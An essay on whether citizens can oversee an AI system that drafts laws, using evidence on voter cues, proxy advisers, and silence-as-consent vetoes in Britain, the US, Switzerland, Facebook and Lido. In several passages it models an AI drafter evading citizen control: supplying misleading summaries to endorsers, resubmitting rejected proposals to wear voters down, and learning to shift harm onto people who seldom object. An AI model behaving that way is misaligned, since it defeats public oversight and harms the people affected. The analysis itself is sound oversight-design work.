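The best-known evidence that endorsements work comes from *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994), which studied five rival car insurance measures on California's November 1988 ballot. The measures were complicated and overlapping, and none was clearly tied to either major party. Insurance companies spent more than $65 million on the campaign, trial lawyers about $15 million and consumer activists about $2 million. Some of the insurers' money went through organisations that looked like consumer groups.

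*Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*, a Los Angeles Times report on a pre-vote poll, lists the sponsors of five insurance measures. Trial lawyers backed Proposition 100, which offered discounts to good drivers. A state assemblyman and an insurance executive backed 101, which would have limited lawyers' fees. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed 103, which offered good-driver discounts and stopped insurers from charging more in certain neighbourhoods. The insurance industry sponsored 104, a "no-fault" scheme, and 106, another limit on lawyers' fees. In the poll, 50 percent supported Nader's measure, 36 percent the trial lawyers' and 28 percent the no-fault scheme. Nader's was the only one of the five to pass.

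Lupia questioned voters in Los Angeles as they left the polls. He tested their knowledge of the ballot measures with four questions of the form "which of these would do X?", scored their answers out of 20, and classed voters who scored 10 or more as well informed. He also recorded whether they knew the insurance industry's position. He then compared each group's votes with those of well-informed voters who also knew that position.

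The table shows how far, in percentage points, poorly informed voters were from that benchmark. The last two columns come from a reanalysis of his data that scores knowledge more strictly.

| Measure | Main backer | Knew the industry's position | Did not know it | Knew it, stricter score | Did not know it, stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
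| 101 | Assemblyman and insurance executive | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| 103 | Ralph Nader | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| 104 | Insurance industry | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| 106 | Insurance industry | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

By Lupia's own scoring, voters who knew little about the measures but knew the insurers' positions voted almost exactly like well-informed voters. Support among voters who knew neither differed from that of well-informed voters by up to 49 percentage points.

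The stricter score matters because the original one gave credit for boxes left blank. Someone answering at random would have counted as well informed about 48 percent of the time, so the well-informed voters, the "encyclopedias" of the title, probably included a fair number of lucky guessers. The stricter score gives no credit for blanks and penalizes wrong answers. Under it, voters who knew the cue match the benchmark less closely than before, but they are still much closer to it than voters who didn't.

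A harder problem is that well-informed people who did *not* know the industry's position voted between 6 and 26 points differently, on Lupia's scoring, from well-informed people who did. Perhaps people learned something from the cue that they couldn't learn from the provisions alone, such as who expected to profit. Or perhaps those who had noticed what the insurers wanted already differed in other ways, such as distrusting insurers. An exit poll can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned the cue at random.

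### What a cue has to tell the voter

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins later worked out when an endorsement can stand in for knowledge, and Burnett and McCubbins (2013) summarise the conditions in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*. The voter has to know who is giving the advice and believe that the adviser understands the subject and wants the same outcome as she does. If she is unsure about their common interest, something else has to give the adviser a reason to be truthful, such as a penalty for lying or a visible expense that only a sincere supporter would bear. When Californians voted on a tobacco tax in 2012, the cigarette company RJ Reynolds spent over $11 million against it, and the Lance Armstrong Foundation, a cancer charity, gave $1.5 million in favour. A voter who knew either figure had good reason to think that donor's position was genuine.

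A little arithmetic shows why knowing the adviser's interests matters so much. Suppose an organisation correctly identifies what serves its own interests with probability *q*, and its interests match the voter's on a share *s* of proposals and are opposed on the rest. If she always follows its advice, her chance of voting correctly is

*s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *q*)

Suppose a voter follows the endorsements of an organisation that correctly judges which vote serves its own interests 90 percent of the time. If it shares her interests on 80 percent of proposals, she votes correctly 74 percent of the time. If it shares her interests on only half of them, she votes correctly 50 percent of the time, however expert it is. If its interests are always opposed to hers and she knows this, she can vote against its advice and be right 90 percent of the time. An insurer's endorsement could help a driver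 who wanted lower premiums in this way.

In elections between candidates, party labels meet these conditions fairly well, because most voters know roughly what the parties want and the label is printed beside the candidate's name. Ballot measures usually carry no such label, so a voter must come across an endorsement beforehand and remember it when she votes. Some groups also choose names that disguise who they are.

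Lupia's earlier dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), models an agenda setter who picks one alternative to the status quo and voters who choose between the two. The agenda setter's position is close to that of an AI drafter facing a ballot veto. The result matches what an informed majority would want only if voters can take cues from enough credible participants. Without enough credible participants, rational voters may choose the outcome they like least, and well-funded interests can exploit this.

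### Do voters use cues, and do they read them correctly?

Scholars cited the insurance study far more confidently than Lupia's own caveats allowed. In *Reconsidering the Rational Public*, a chapter first published in 2000, Kuklinski and Quirk (2012) objected that anyone who claims shortcuts make up for voters' lack of information must show both that most citizens routinely use particular shortcuts in particular situations and that using them leads to good decisions. *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* (2023) adds that the dispute has been hard to settle because the two sides have never agreed on what a good decision is. For a citizen veto, the test is whether cues lead to correct votes.

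Lupia did not test that directly. He compared people who knew the cue with people who knew the facts, and assumed that the second group had voted in line with their preferences. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tried to check this assumption in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*. On election day in November 2008, their students interviewed 1,002 voters leaving 13 polling places in San Diego about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities produce half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. Early in the interview, voters said whether they favoured a large increase in renewable power even if it raised electricity rates. About eight minutes later, they said how they had voted. They also answered two factual questions about the measure and one about the position of the power companies, which had paid for most of the almost $30 million campaign against it.

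People who knew the companies' position voted in line with their preferences about as often as people who knew the facts, as Lupia would have predicted, but so did people who knew neither. Overall, 26 percent voted against their stated preference, and most of these were supporters of renewable energy who voted No. Among those who favoured renewable energy, 36 percent voted No, while 12.5 percent of those who opposed it voted Yes. Burnett and colleagues read this as a sign of a "defensive no", the habit of rejecting whatever seems complicated.

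I would not conclude from this that cues are useless.

 

The groups were small. Only 2.4 percent of voters, about 17 people, answered all three knowledge questions correctly. The estimated share of renewable-energy supporters who voted Yes ranged from 36 to 62 percent across the best-informed groups, and even those two figures were not statistically distinguishable. Some voters may have used a cue and forgotten it before the interview. Others may have liked renewable energy but thought Proposition 7 was a bad way to get it.

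Burnett and McCubbins then ran larger surveys before the 2012 primaries, with 1,066 people in North Carolina and 1,165 registered voters in California. They asked about a ban on same-sex marriage, a change to legislators' term limits and the tobacco tax. The endorsers were prominent and included President Obama, the California Republican Party and the American Heart Association. Knowing an endorsement had a significant effect on people's votes in seven of fifteen tests, changing the probability of a given vote by as much as 50 percent. They also cite three survey experiments by Burnett and Janine Parry in which a governor's endorsement worked for only one measure. These were well-publicised questions, so the results for an obscure proposal would probably be weaker.

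Voters' own explanations also suggest that they don't rely heavily on endorsements. EVIC's *Can voters make decisions on initiatives* reports that, in a survey about legalising marijuana in California, information from interest groups ranked very low among the reasons people gave for their vote. People don't always know or admit what influenced them, though.

Misreading an endorsement is worse than ignoring it. In *Heuristic Projection*, Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023) asked 3,178 Americans to place interest groups, drawn from the 45 that had raised the most campaign money, on a scale from liberal to conservative. About 40 percent of the answers were "don't know". People were only about 10 percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal. They also tended to assume that groups agreed with them. Liberals more often placed conservative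 groups as liberal or moderate than as conservative, and conservatives made the same mistake about liberal groups.

In two further surveys of nearly 4,000 people each, Broockman and colleagues showed some people a real interest group's rating of their own representative in Congress and asked everyone to guess how their representative had voted on real bills. People who saw no rating got 68 percent right. Seeing a relevant rating lowered accuracy by 0.3 points in the first survey, which could be chance, and raised it by 1.7 points in the second. But the ratings did change how much people thought their representative agreed with them. Out of eight or nine votes, people who saw a positive rating believed they agreed with about 0.36 more than people who saw a negative one. They also supported the representative more, even when the group's position was opposed to their own.

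In the formula above, these people acted as if *s* were close to 1 for every group they had never heard of. Under a citizen veto, an organisation with a pleasant name could then win Yes votes for its favourite proposal from people the proposal would hurt.

Party labels can mislead even people who know a lot about politics. *Heuristics Behaving Badly* used a 2006 survey to examine what citizens knew about their senators' positions on seven prominent votes. Politically interested people were the most likely to know a senator's position when the senator voted with the party, but also the most likely to get it wrong when the senator broke with the party, because they trusted the party label. A cue summarises how its sender usually behaves, so it fails in the unusual cases where a veto might be needed.

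### The defence of shortcuts

Lupia and McCubbins reply, as quoted by Newswise (1998), that a reasoned choice "requires the ability to predict the consequences of actions" but not full information. This is surely right in principle. Nobody needs to read an insurance contract line by line to know that it will raise her premium. Their critics dispute how often voters can make that prediction from the cues they have.

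The experiments may also understate how well cues work in a real campaign. Broockman and colleagues concede that the perverse effects they found may be short-lived, or may disappear once opponents explain who a group is and what it wants. They also tested ratings of politicians, and inferring a position on a bill from a score out of 100 is harder than interpreting "The insurers want you to vote Yes."

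Burnett and colleagues suggest printing key facts and trustworthy endorsements on the ballot, like a nutrition label, and Burnett and McCubbins repeat the suggestion. Voters would not have to remember the endorsements, but officials would have to decide whose to print. This would help less if voters misjudged what an endorser stands for. Primo expected that voters without party labels might rely on knowing that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, opposed a measure or that the Chamber of Commerce supported it. In a survey experiment on a ballot issue, he found that disclosing who paid for a campaign added little to what voters learned from other sources. Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, would rather give voters the findings of citizen panels that have studied a measure in depth.

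The evidence suggests only that cues can help uninformed voters vote much as informed ones do when a few well-known interests fight openly over a measure, as insurers, lawyers and Nader did in 1988. If 3,000 proposals came up each year, most would have no such fight.

### Endorsers have to read too

An endorsement saves voters from reading a proposal only because someone else has read it. Suppose an organisation employs four analysts who each work 200 days a year and need one day to study a proposal and write a recommendation. It can cover 800 proposals a year, which is 27 percent of 3,000 proposals and less than 3 percent of 30,000.

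Five organisations of this size could cover all 3,000 proposals if they divided the work, with capacity to spare. If each picked its 800 at random, about 640 proposals would get no recommendation. If all five studied the same 800 prominent ones, which is what donors and journalists would encourage, 2,200 would get none. With 30,000 proposals, 26,000 would get none even if the organisations divided the work perfectly.

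If endorsers specialised, fishing unions would certainly read fishing rules, but people who eat tuna probably wouldn't have an organisation to study the quota. Downs's point about producers applies to endorsers as well as to voters.

Voters would also have trouble interpreting an endorser's silence. If a conservation group makes no recommendation on a proposal, the group may have found nothing wrong with it or may not have read it. The group could publish a list of the proposals it has studied, but a citizen facing thousands of them would have little time to check it. She would do better to give a standing instruction to vote as the group advises, and large investors have done something similar for decades.

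### Shareholders and their advisers

A fund that tracks a broad stock-market index may own shares in thousands of companies. Each company holds a yearly meeting where shareholders vote on directors, executive pay and other questions, and many meetings fall within a few months in spring. Few funds have the staff to study every ballot, so many buy recommendations from *proxy advisers*, firms that research company ballots and advise investors how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the American market.

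As Downs would have expected, Iliev and Lowry (2015) found in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* that more than a quarter of US mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS recommendations, and that funds were more likely to reach their own view if they had more to gain from research or could do it more cheaply.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that funds follow the adviser, since both may dislike the same pay package. Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, addressed this problem by using a cutoff in ISS's rules. ISS examined executive pay more closely at companies whose shareholder returns fell below the cutoff, so companies just below it received more negative recommendations than very similar companies just above it. From the difference in votes, they estimated that a negative recommendation reduced support for a pay package by 25 percentage points in 2010 and 2011.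 That is far larger than any effect of ballot length or position on support for a proposition.

Some investors go further and let the adviser's software fill in and submit their ballots unless somebody steps in. Critics, many of them company managers and their lobby groups, call this *robo-voting*. They complain that a mistaken recommendation can turn into thousands of votes before the company has time to respond, and that fund managers are giving up a judgement their clients pay them to exercise. Advisers reply that investors choose the voting policy, which is often custom-made, and can override any vote.

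Both sides are partly right, because automatic voting covers two different practices. An investor who writes her own policy and has software apply it has made a judgement, if only a general one, while an investor who accepts the adviser's standard policy has mostly relied on someone else's. In the model in *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019), shareholders do less research of their own when advice is available, so an adviser makes the overall result better informed only if its information is good enough to make up for the research it displaces.

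American politicians and courts have recently argued over the advisers' power. In July 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that selling voting advice does not count as soliciting votes, which undercut the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in its attempt to regulate advisers on that basis. Texas passed a law requiring advisers to disclose when their advice is based on non-financial factors, but a federal judge blocked its enforcement against ISS and Glass Lewis in August 2025, just before it was due to take effect. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC to reconsider its rules on proxy advisers and asked the Federal Trade Commission to look into possible anticompetitive conduct.

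Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that from 2027 it would offer clients a choice of perspectives instead of a single set of standard recommendations. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside advisers for votes at US companies and rely on its own staff and an in-house AI system. If other investors do the same, fewer votes will depend on the same two firms, but the number of separate judgements will rise only if the replacements don't all use the same analysis.

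Citizens would be in a weaker position than these investors. A fund can pay for advice and has a legal duty to its clients, while a citizen has no such duty and little reason to spend money on voting well. One adviser can also serve many investors, because they broadly want the same thing, a good return. Citizens want different things, so they would need a wider range of endorsers, each with enough analysts to keep up.

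### A million voters and five organisations

Suppose a million people vote on every proposal, and each votes as one of five organisations recommends. If each organisation has 200,000 followers, the million votes reflect only five judgements, and the jury theorem applies as if there were five voters.

The table shows how often the majority would be right, assuming every voter wants the same outcome and the organisations make mistakes independently.

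| Each judgement is right | A million separate judgements | Five organisations of equal size | Five organisations, one with most of the followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | almost 100% | 68% | 60% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 94% | 80% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 99.9% | 95% |

Five judgements can be enough if they are accurate. If the organisations are right 80 percent of the time about good and bad proposals alike, citizens would veto 94 percent of the bad proposals and 6 percent of the good ones, which is better than most electorates could do on questions they hadn't studied. If the organisations are right only 60 percent of the time, citizens would veto 68 percent of the bad proposals and 32 percent of the good ones, and having more followers would not improve either figure.

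The organisations might also share a source. Suppose that on one proposal in ten, all five rely on the same misleading summary, perhaps the one the AI drafter supplied, and all get it wrong. Even if each is right 80 percent of the time on the rest, the majority is right on only about 85 percent of proposals overall. If the drafter did supply the summary, the veto on those proposals reflects only the drafter's judgement.

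People who read for themselves would have little chance of correcting such a mistake. When the five organisations split three to two, the narrowest result possible, the margin is 200,000 votes. If another 30,000 citizens studied the proposal and all voted the other way, the margin would still be 170,000.

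## What happens when silence counts as consent?

Under a triggered veto that required 20,000 objections, those 30,000 readers could stop the proposal by themselves, however many people had followed a mistaken endorsement. This form of veto therefore suits a public in which few people read the proposals, as long as those few notice the bad ones and object before the deadline.

Several institutions treat silence as consent, and most of them veto almost nothing. This could be because the drafters write acceptable rules or because nobody is paying attention.

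### Britain's forty-day window

British ministers write much of the country's detailed law as statutory instruments, using powers Parliament gave them in earlier Acts. The most common type, called "made negative", becomes law when a minister signs it and remains law unless either House of Parliament votes to annul it within 40 days. If neither House does, Parliament counts as having consented, as Vangimalla and West (2022) explain in *Living on a prayer (motion)*. Ministers laid 904 made negative instruments before Parliament in the 2019–21 session, 65 percent of the total.

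A member who wants to annul an instrument files a motion known as a *prayer*. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, report that the House of Commons has rejected only six made-negative instruments since the Statutory Instruments Act of 1946: four in 1951, one in 1953 and one in 1979. A government list in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, also has six Commons annulments, but it omits the four from 1951 and includes one from 1970, two from 1975 and one from 1977. The government warned that the list might be incomplete, and both of the 1975 annulments were on the government's own motion. Even if every entry on both lists is correct, the Commons has annulled only ten instruments in about eighty years. The government list also has one annulment by the House of Lords, in 2000.

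*The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the UK House of Lords Constitution Committee, gives a broader count. Since 1950, Parliament had rejected 16 of more than 169,000 statutory instruments of all kinds, or about one in 10,000. This rate makes vetoes look rarer than they are, because only about 1,200 of the 3,000 to 3,500 instruments issued in a typical year came before Parliament for scrutiny. If that share held throughout the period, Parliament could have rejected about 60,000 instruments and rejected about one in 4,000 of them.

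Attempts at a veto are rare too. UK Parliament's *Made negative All work packages* listed 4,196 made-negative instruments in October 2025. Its *Made negative Motion (prayer) to stop the instrument being law tabled* lists 82 such motions in the Commons from July 2017 to July 2025. If the two records cover the same years, members objected to about 2 percent of the instruments.

Two committees do most of the systematic reading. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments checks whether instruments are lawful and properly drafted. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines the policy in every instrument that either House could debate. It has ten members and five staff, according to its *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026). Other members of Parliament mostly depend on parties and campaigners to tell them what to oppose. Many of the 82 prayers concern welfare benefits,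 housing for asylum seekers or trade with Northern Ireland, all subjects with organised opponents.

### Congress and the calendar

The US Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a rule issued by a federal agency. Members must introduce a resolution within 60 legislative days of receiving the rule, both chambers must pass it, and the president must sign it. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026), the Senate can pass such a resolution by a simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. The agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorises it.

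Congress and presidents had used the Congressional Review Act to cancel 20 rules before 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. They cancelled another 22 in 2025, Ballotpedia reported that December. President Trump signed 38 of the 42 resolutions, and presidents vetoed 17 others. Judging by the yearly totals of final rules, agencies issued roughly 100,000 over this period, so about one in 2,400 was cancelled.

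Presidents rarely want to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the Act works mainly when the presidency changes party. E&E News' *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* explains that rules from a president's final weeks are the most exposed. The Act's "lookback" provision gives Congress a new period early in the next session to review rules that arrived late in the last one. The Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning* estimated that the Senate could use its fast procedure until late May 2026 against rules from late 2025.

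A rule's risk of cancellation therefore depends heavily on when the agency issues it. A rule issued in March 2023 was practically safe, while an identical one issued in December 2024 faced a hostile Congress and a president willing to sign its cancellation. The Trump administration also opened more decisions to veto by submitting Biden-era actions to Congress that had not traditionally been treated as rules. In December 2025 the president signed resolutions cancelling land-use plans for parts of Alaska, Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming.

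Democrats are preparing to take control of Congress after the November 2026 midterm elections. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026) suggests that the Act may then take on a different role. A Democratic Congress could pass resolutions against the Trump administration's rules, but the president could veto those resolutions. Congress might then object to rules more often but still rarely cancel them.

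### Swiss signatures start a vote

In Switzerland, opponents of a law can force a national vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Eight cantons acting together can also force a vote. Swissinfo's *Swiss direct democracy* reports that about 6 percent of parliamentary decisions have gone to a vote in this way since 1874. By 2021, voters had decided 200 of these optional referendums and approved 116 of the laws, or 58 percent. By March 2024 the total was 209 and the approval rate was still 58 percent, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024).

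If 6 percent of acts reach a vote and 42 percent of those fail, voters reject about 2.5 percent of all acts, or one in 40. That is roughly a hundred times the British rate, but still so few that someone who looked only at the number of vetoes might think the Swiss barely use their power.

The two steps keep a determined minority from blocking a law by itself. If 50,000 signatures had been enough to block a law, Switzerland would have lost 116 laws that its voters went on to approve. The threshold can also be lower when it only starts a vote. In Switzerland it is a little under 1 percent of the electorate, which would be about 90 people in the town with the bus line. At that threshold, the 180 residents who disliked the new route could have forced a vote, even though they were too few to reach the 500 objections needed to block it.

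With 3,000 proposals a year, challenges to 6 percent of them would produce 180 votes, or 45 on each quarterly ballot. That is many fewer than the 750 there would be if every proposal went to a vote, but still far more than Swiss voters have ever faced. The share challenged might also fall as the number of proposals grew, because gathering signatures takes money and volunteers. If the country's parties and associations could manage 15 petitions a year, they could challenge 6 percent of 250 laws but only 0.5 percent of 3,000.

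### Facebook users and token holders

Facebook gave its users a similar two-step veto in 2009, after a protest against its new terms of service. If more than 7,000 users commented on a proposed change to its main policies, the company would hold a vote. The result would bind the company if at least 30 percent of active users took part.

Facebook's first user vote, in April 2009, drew about 665,000 of some 200 million users, and about three quarters of those voting supported the company's new terms. In June 2012, about 340,000 people voted and 87 percent opposed a new privacy policy. In December 2012, about 670,000 voted on a package that would abolish the voting system, and 88 percent opposed it. That result would have been binding only if some 300 million of Facebook's roughly one billion users had voted. The company adopted the changes after both 2012 votes and held no more votes.

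Privacy campaigners had found it easy to collect 7,000 comments, but no campaign could have reached 30 percent turnout. Under the turnout rule, everyone who stayed away counted as accepting the change, including the many who had never heard of it. Under the Swiss rule, which has no minimum turnout, both 2012 proposals would have failed. That result might not have reflected what most users wanted either, because people who disliked the changes had more reason to vote.

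Members of blockchain organisations vote on how to manage shared software and money, with votes weighted by the number of digital tokens each person holds. Some of these organisations have adopted triggered vetoes to spare their members from constant voting. Lido, which pools its users' holdings of the cryptocurrency ether, introduced one called Easy Track in 2021. A routine motion, such as paying a grant from an agreed budget, takes effect after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5 percent of all tokens object. Larger decisions still go to an ordinary vote.

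A veto takes five million of the billion Lido tokens. A single large investor can hold that many and, with so much at stake, has good reason to watch the motions. This avoids the problem Downs described, because the investor can act alone and bears much of any loss, but it does so by giving the rich more power. A citizen veto that counted people equally would have nobody in that position.

The table compares the vetoes over laws and over Facebook's policies.

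| | Acts open to veto | What a veto takes | Acts vetoed | Who mainly watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British made-negative instruments | 904 in the 2019–21 session | A vote of either House within 40 days | 6 to 10 by the Commons since 1946 | Two committees, opposition parties, campaigners |
| US Congressional Review Act | About 100,000 rules since 1996 | A resolution within 60 legislative days, passed by both chambers and signed by the president | 42 by December 2025 | Members of Congress, industry and campaign groups |
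| Swiss optional referendum | About 3,500 acts since 1874 | 50,000 signatures in 100 days, then a majority vote | About 88 by March 2024 | Parties, business associations, unions, cantons |
| Facebook user votes | Changes to its main policies, 2009–2012 | 7,000 comments, then a majority vote with 30 percent turnout | None | Privacy campaigners |

The British and American figures are an imperfect guide to a citizen veto. A British government normally has a majority in the Commons, so the members who could annul its instruments are mostly its own supporters. Citizens would have no such loyalty to an AI drafter and might veto more often.

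### Five vetoes, two kinds of drafter

Suppose that in each of two countries an AI drafter writes 1,000 proposals a year and citizens veto five, all of them bad, for a veto rate of 0.5 percent. In the first country, the drafter has learned what citizens accept and writes only six bad proposals, so citizens stop 83 percent of them and one takes effect. Pettit would recognise this as the kind of control an editor has over contributors who know her taste. In the second country, the drafter writes 100 bad proposals, so citizens stop only 5 percent of them, 95 take effect, and the veto gives citizens little control.

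The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made the classic case for the hopeful reading in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). Scholars had accused Congress of neglecting its duty to supervise federal agencies because it seldom investigated them. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress had chosen to supervise mainly through *fire alarms*, which are rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. They contrasted these with *police patrols*, in which Congress inspects a sample of agency decisions for violations.

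They argued that legislators prefer fire alarms for several reasons. On patrol, legislators spend much of their time on decisions that trouble nobody, and they miss every violation outside their sample. With fire alarms, the people affected do most of the searching at their own expense, and legislators can take credit for helping them. Laws are also often vague, so legislators may not know what they would count as a violation until someone complains.

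The same reasoning applies to citizens with little time. If organised groups raised the alarm about 180 of the 3,000 proposals and a citizen ignored the rest, her 24 hours a year would give her eight minutes for each, instead of the 29 seconds she would have if she reviewed all 3,000. She would also avoid checking hundreds of harmless proposals, a tedious task that can dull even a conscientious reviewer's attention.

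The British Parliament offers some evidence that disputed measures get more attention when debate waits for an objection. Under the "affirmative" procedure, Parliament must approve each instrument, much as citizens would have to decide on every proposal under a ballot veto. Vangimalla and West found that the median Commons debate on these instruments in 2019–21 lasted 20 minutes, and 37 debates lasted ten minutes or less. Made-negative instruments are debated only if somebody objects, and their median debate lasted 70 minutes. Longer debates are to be expected, since members picked these instruments because they were controversial, but letting members choose is meant to direct attention to such instruments.

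Fire alarms protect people only if someone can raise them. Suppose organised groups notice 90 percent of the bad proposals that hurt their members and gather enough objections in time against two thirds of those, so that they stop 60 percent in all. If nobody speaks for the people who are hurt, perhaps 10 percent of the bad proposals get noticed and a third of those attract enough objections, so only about 3 percent fail. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that even disadvantaged groups now often had spokesmen, but people who eat tuna probably still have none.

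This bias could grow if developers trained an AI drafter on past vetoes. The drafter would propose fewer policies that hurt organised groups, but it might do so by shifting the harm to people who seldom object. There would then be fewer vetoes, and the veto would seem to be working even though the policies did as much harm as before.

### When drafters adapt before a veto

Switzerland is the best example of drafters changing laws because they fear a veto. Before an important bill goes to parliament, the government sends a draft to the cantons, parties and interest groups, and normally gives them at least three months to comment. Anyone else may comment too. The political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the threat of a referendum had turned Swiss lawmaking into negotiation, in which officials try to satisfy any group strong enough to force a vote. Swissinfo likewise reports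 that, to avoid a popular vote, elected officials look for a compromise when they draft a law.

The 94 percent of acts that nobody challenges include many that officials had already changed to satisfy possible challengers, so counting only the laws that voters reject would miss most of the referendum's effect. The drawback is that groups able to collect 50,000 signatures get more attention during consultation than groups that can't.

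Drafters have reason to adapt only if a veto is likely enough and they would lose something from it. Suppose a policy is worth 10 points to an AI drafter's operators in the form they prefer, 7 points in a form that citizens would accept, and nothing if citizens veto it. With a 20 percent chance of a veto, the preferred form is worth 8 points on average, so the operators will send it. They would do better with the acceptable form only if the chance of a veto were above 30 percent.

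The operators have even less reason to adapt if they can try again soon after a veto. If they can send the acceptable form a week later, they should always try the preferred form first. Even with a 90 percent chance of a veto, doing so is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 points, ignoring the delay, compared with 7 for sending the acceptable form first. Human drafters usually lose more than a week, and a rejected Swiss law may take years to rewrite, but an AI could produce a new draft in minutes.

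The US ban on "substantially the same" rules gives a veto much more serious consequences, but it can also stop an agency from issuing a better version of a rule that had one serious flaw. British ministers may revise a rejected instrument and present it again. The Lords Constitution Committee wanted them to do so more readily, and said that a defeat need not be momentous or fatal. For an AI drafter, a waiting period before resubmission might be a reasonable compromise, since it would discourage repeated attempts to wear the public down while still allowing a better version.

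### How to tell adaptation from neglect

If drafters are adapting, their drafts should change when people object. Switzerland does well on this test because consultation lets people object before the text is final. In Britain, the clearest evidence comes from checks made before an instrument reaches Parliament. Departments routinely send draft affirmative instruments to the lawyers of the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments for these checks. Only one of the 138 instruments that the committee reported to Parliament in the 2024–26 session was a draft affirmative, according to its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* (2026). Departments may also take more care over instruments that Parliament has to approve, but the early check probably helps.

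Objections can also bring change without a veto. In October 2026 the Home Office agreed to notify Parliament of future concessions outside the immigration rules after the Lords scrutiny committee raised the matter (Electronic Immigration Network, *Home Office to notify Parliament of future immigration rules concessions*). The committee still called the arrangements unsatisfactory. In September 2024, members of both Houses filed prayers against regulations that took winter fuel payments away from most pensioners. The Commons voted to keep the regulations, but ministers restored the payments to most pensioners the following year. A count of vetoes would include neither case. The winter fuel reversal, though, probably owed more to public anger and fear of losing votes than to the veto procedure.

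For silence to count as consent, someone also has to read the proposals. *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* (Fowler, 2023) reports that the Lords scrutiny committee received more than 40 pages of submissions about one instrument on trade with Northern Ireland. Organised groups had plainly studied that instrument. A public record of who had read each proposal would let officials check whether the others had been read too. If no group had opened 2,000 of the 3,000 proposals, the lack of objections to those 2,000 would not be evidence that people accepted them.

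Parliament then has to decide on readers' objections before the deadline, and the House of Commons often fails to do this. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, so the ministers who wrote an instrument largely decide whether members can debate a motion to annul it. According to Fowler's figures, members filed motions against 28 negative instruments from December 2019 to March 2023, and the Commons debated 11 of them. Fifty-two members from five parties signed a motion to annul the order that blocked Scotland's gender recognition bill, but the Commons never debated the motion.

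Even a debate may come too late. Fox and Fowler found that, of the eight made-negative instruments debated in the 2019–21 session, five were debated after the 40 days had run out. Nobody knows whether a vote to reject would then legally bind the government. Some debates also take place in a committee, on a motion that the committee has "considered" the instrument. As Fowler points out, members who want to vote against the instrument must therefore vote that they have not considered it.

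British instruments can also take effect before the 40 days are over. By convention, ministers should present a made-negative instrument at least 21 days before it comes into force, but they broke this rule 17 times between November 2023 and early May 2024, according to *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (England, 2024). People may already have adapted to a law by the time anyone objects to it. Switzerland avoids most of these problems by giving opponents 100 days to collect signatures and requiring the government to hold a vote if they collect enough.

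The most direct check is to compare vetoes with the acts that independent reviewers find faulty. The Joint Committee examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 session and reported 138 of them, about 10 percent, to Parliament. It cited defective drafting 49 times and, 21 times, doubts about whether the minister had the legal power to make the instrument. However, the Commons has not annulled any instrument since 1979.

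Members' objections rarely matched the committee's findings either. In April 2024, members prayed against two instruments on import controls that the committee also faulted that year. But by the spring of 2025, ministers had made eight of the 15 instruments that the committee faulted on more than one ground, and none of the eight is on Parliament's list of Commons prayers. Members and reviewers were evidently looking for different things. In about a tenth of the instruments, the reviewers found something they thought Parliament should know, which the veto figures alone don't show. This doesn't mean that members should have annulled all 138, because the committee isn't allowed to judge the policy behind an instrument, and ministers can correct a legal mistake without a veto.

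For a citizen veto, the reviewers would have to judge the policy itself by citizens' preferences, not their own. Suppose they study 200 proposals chosen at random and find 20 bad ones, and citizens vetoed only one of those. Citizens are then stopping about 5 percent of bad proposals, and the low veto rate is mostly due to neglect. If the reviewers find only one bad proposal among the 200, the drafter is probably writing what citizens want. But one bad proposal is too few to tell whether citizens would veto the next.

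## Do people keep checking when almost every proposal is good?

The better an AI drafter becomes, the less a citizen gains by checking its work. Studying a proposal helps her only if it is bad, since she would have let a good one through anyway. In the town with the bus line, half an hour spent studying a bad proposal was worth 20 cents to a resident. If she can't tell beforehand which proposals are bad, the half hour is worth 2 cents on average when one in ten is bad, and a fifth of a cent when one in a hundred is.

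The town gains less too. If all 10,000 residents read every proposal, each hour of reading saves $40 when one in ten proposals is bad, but only $4 when one in a hundred is. People would therefore be sensible to check somewhat less, but they may also become worse at noticing faults in the proposals they do read.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

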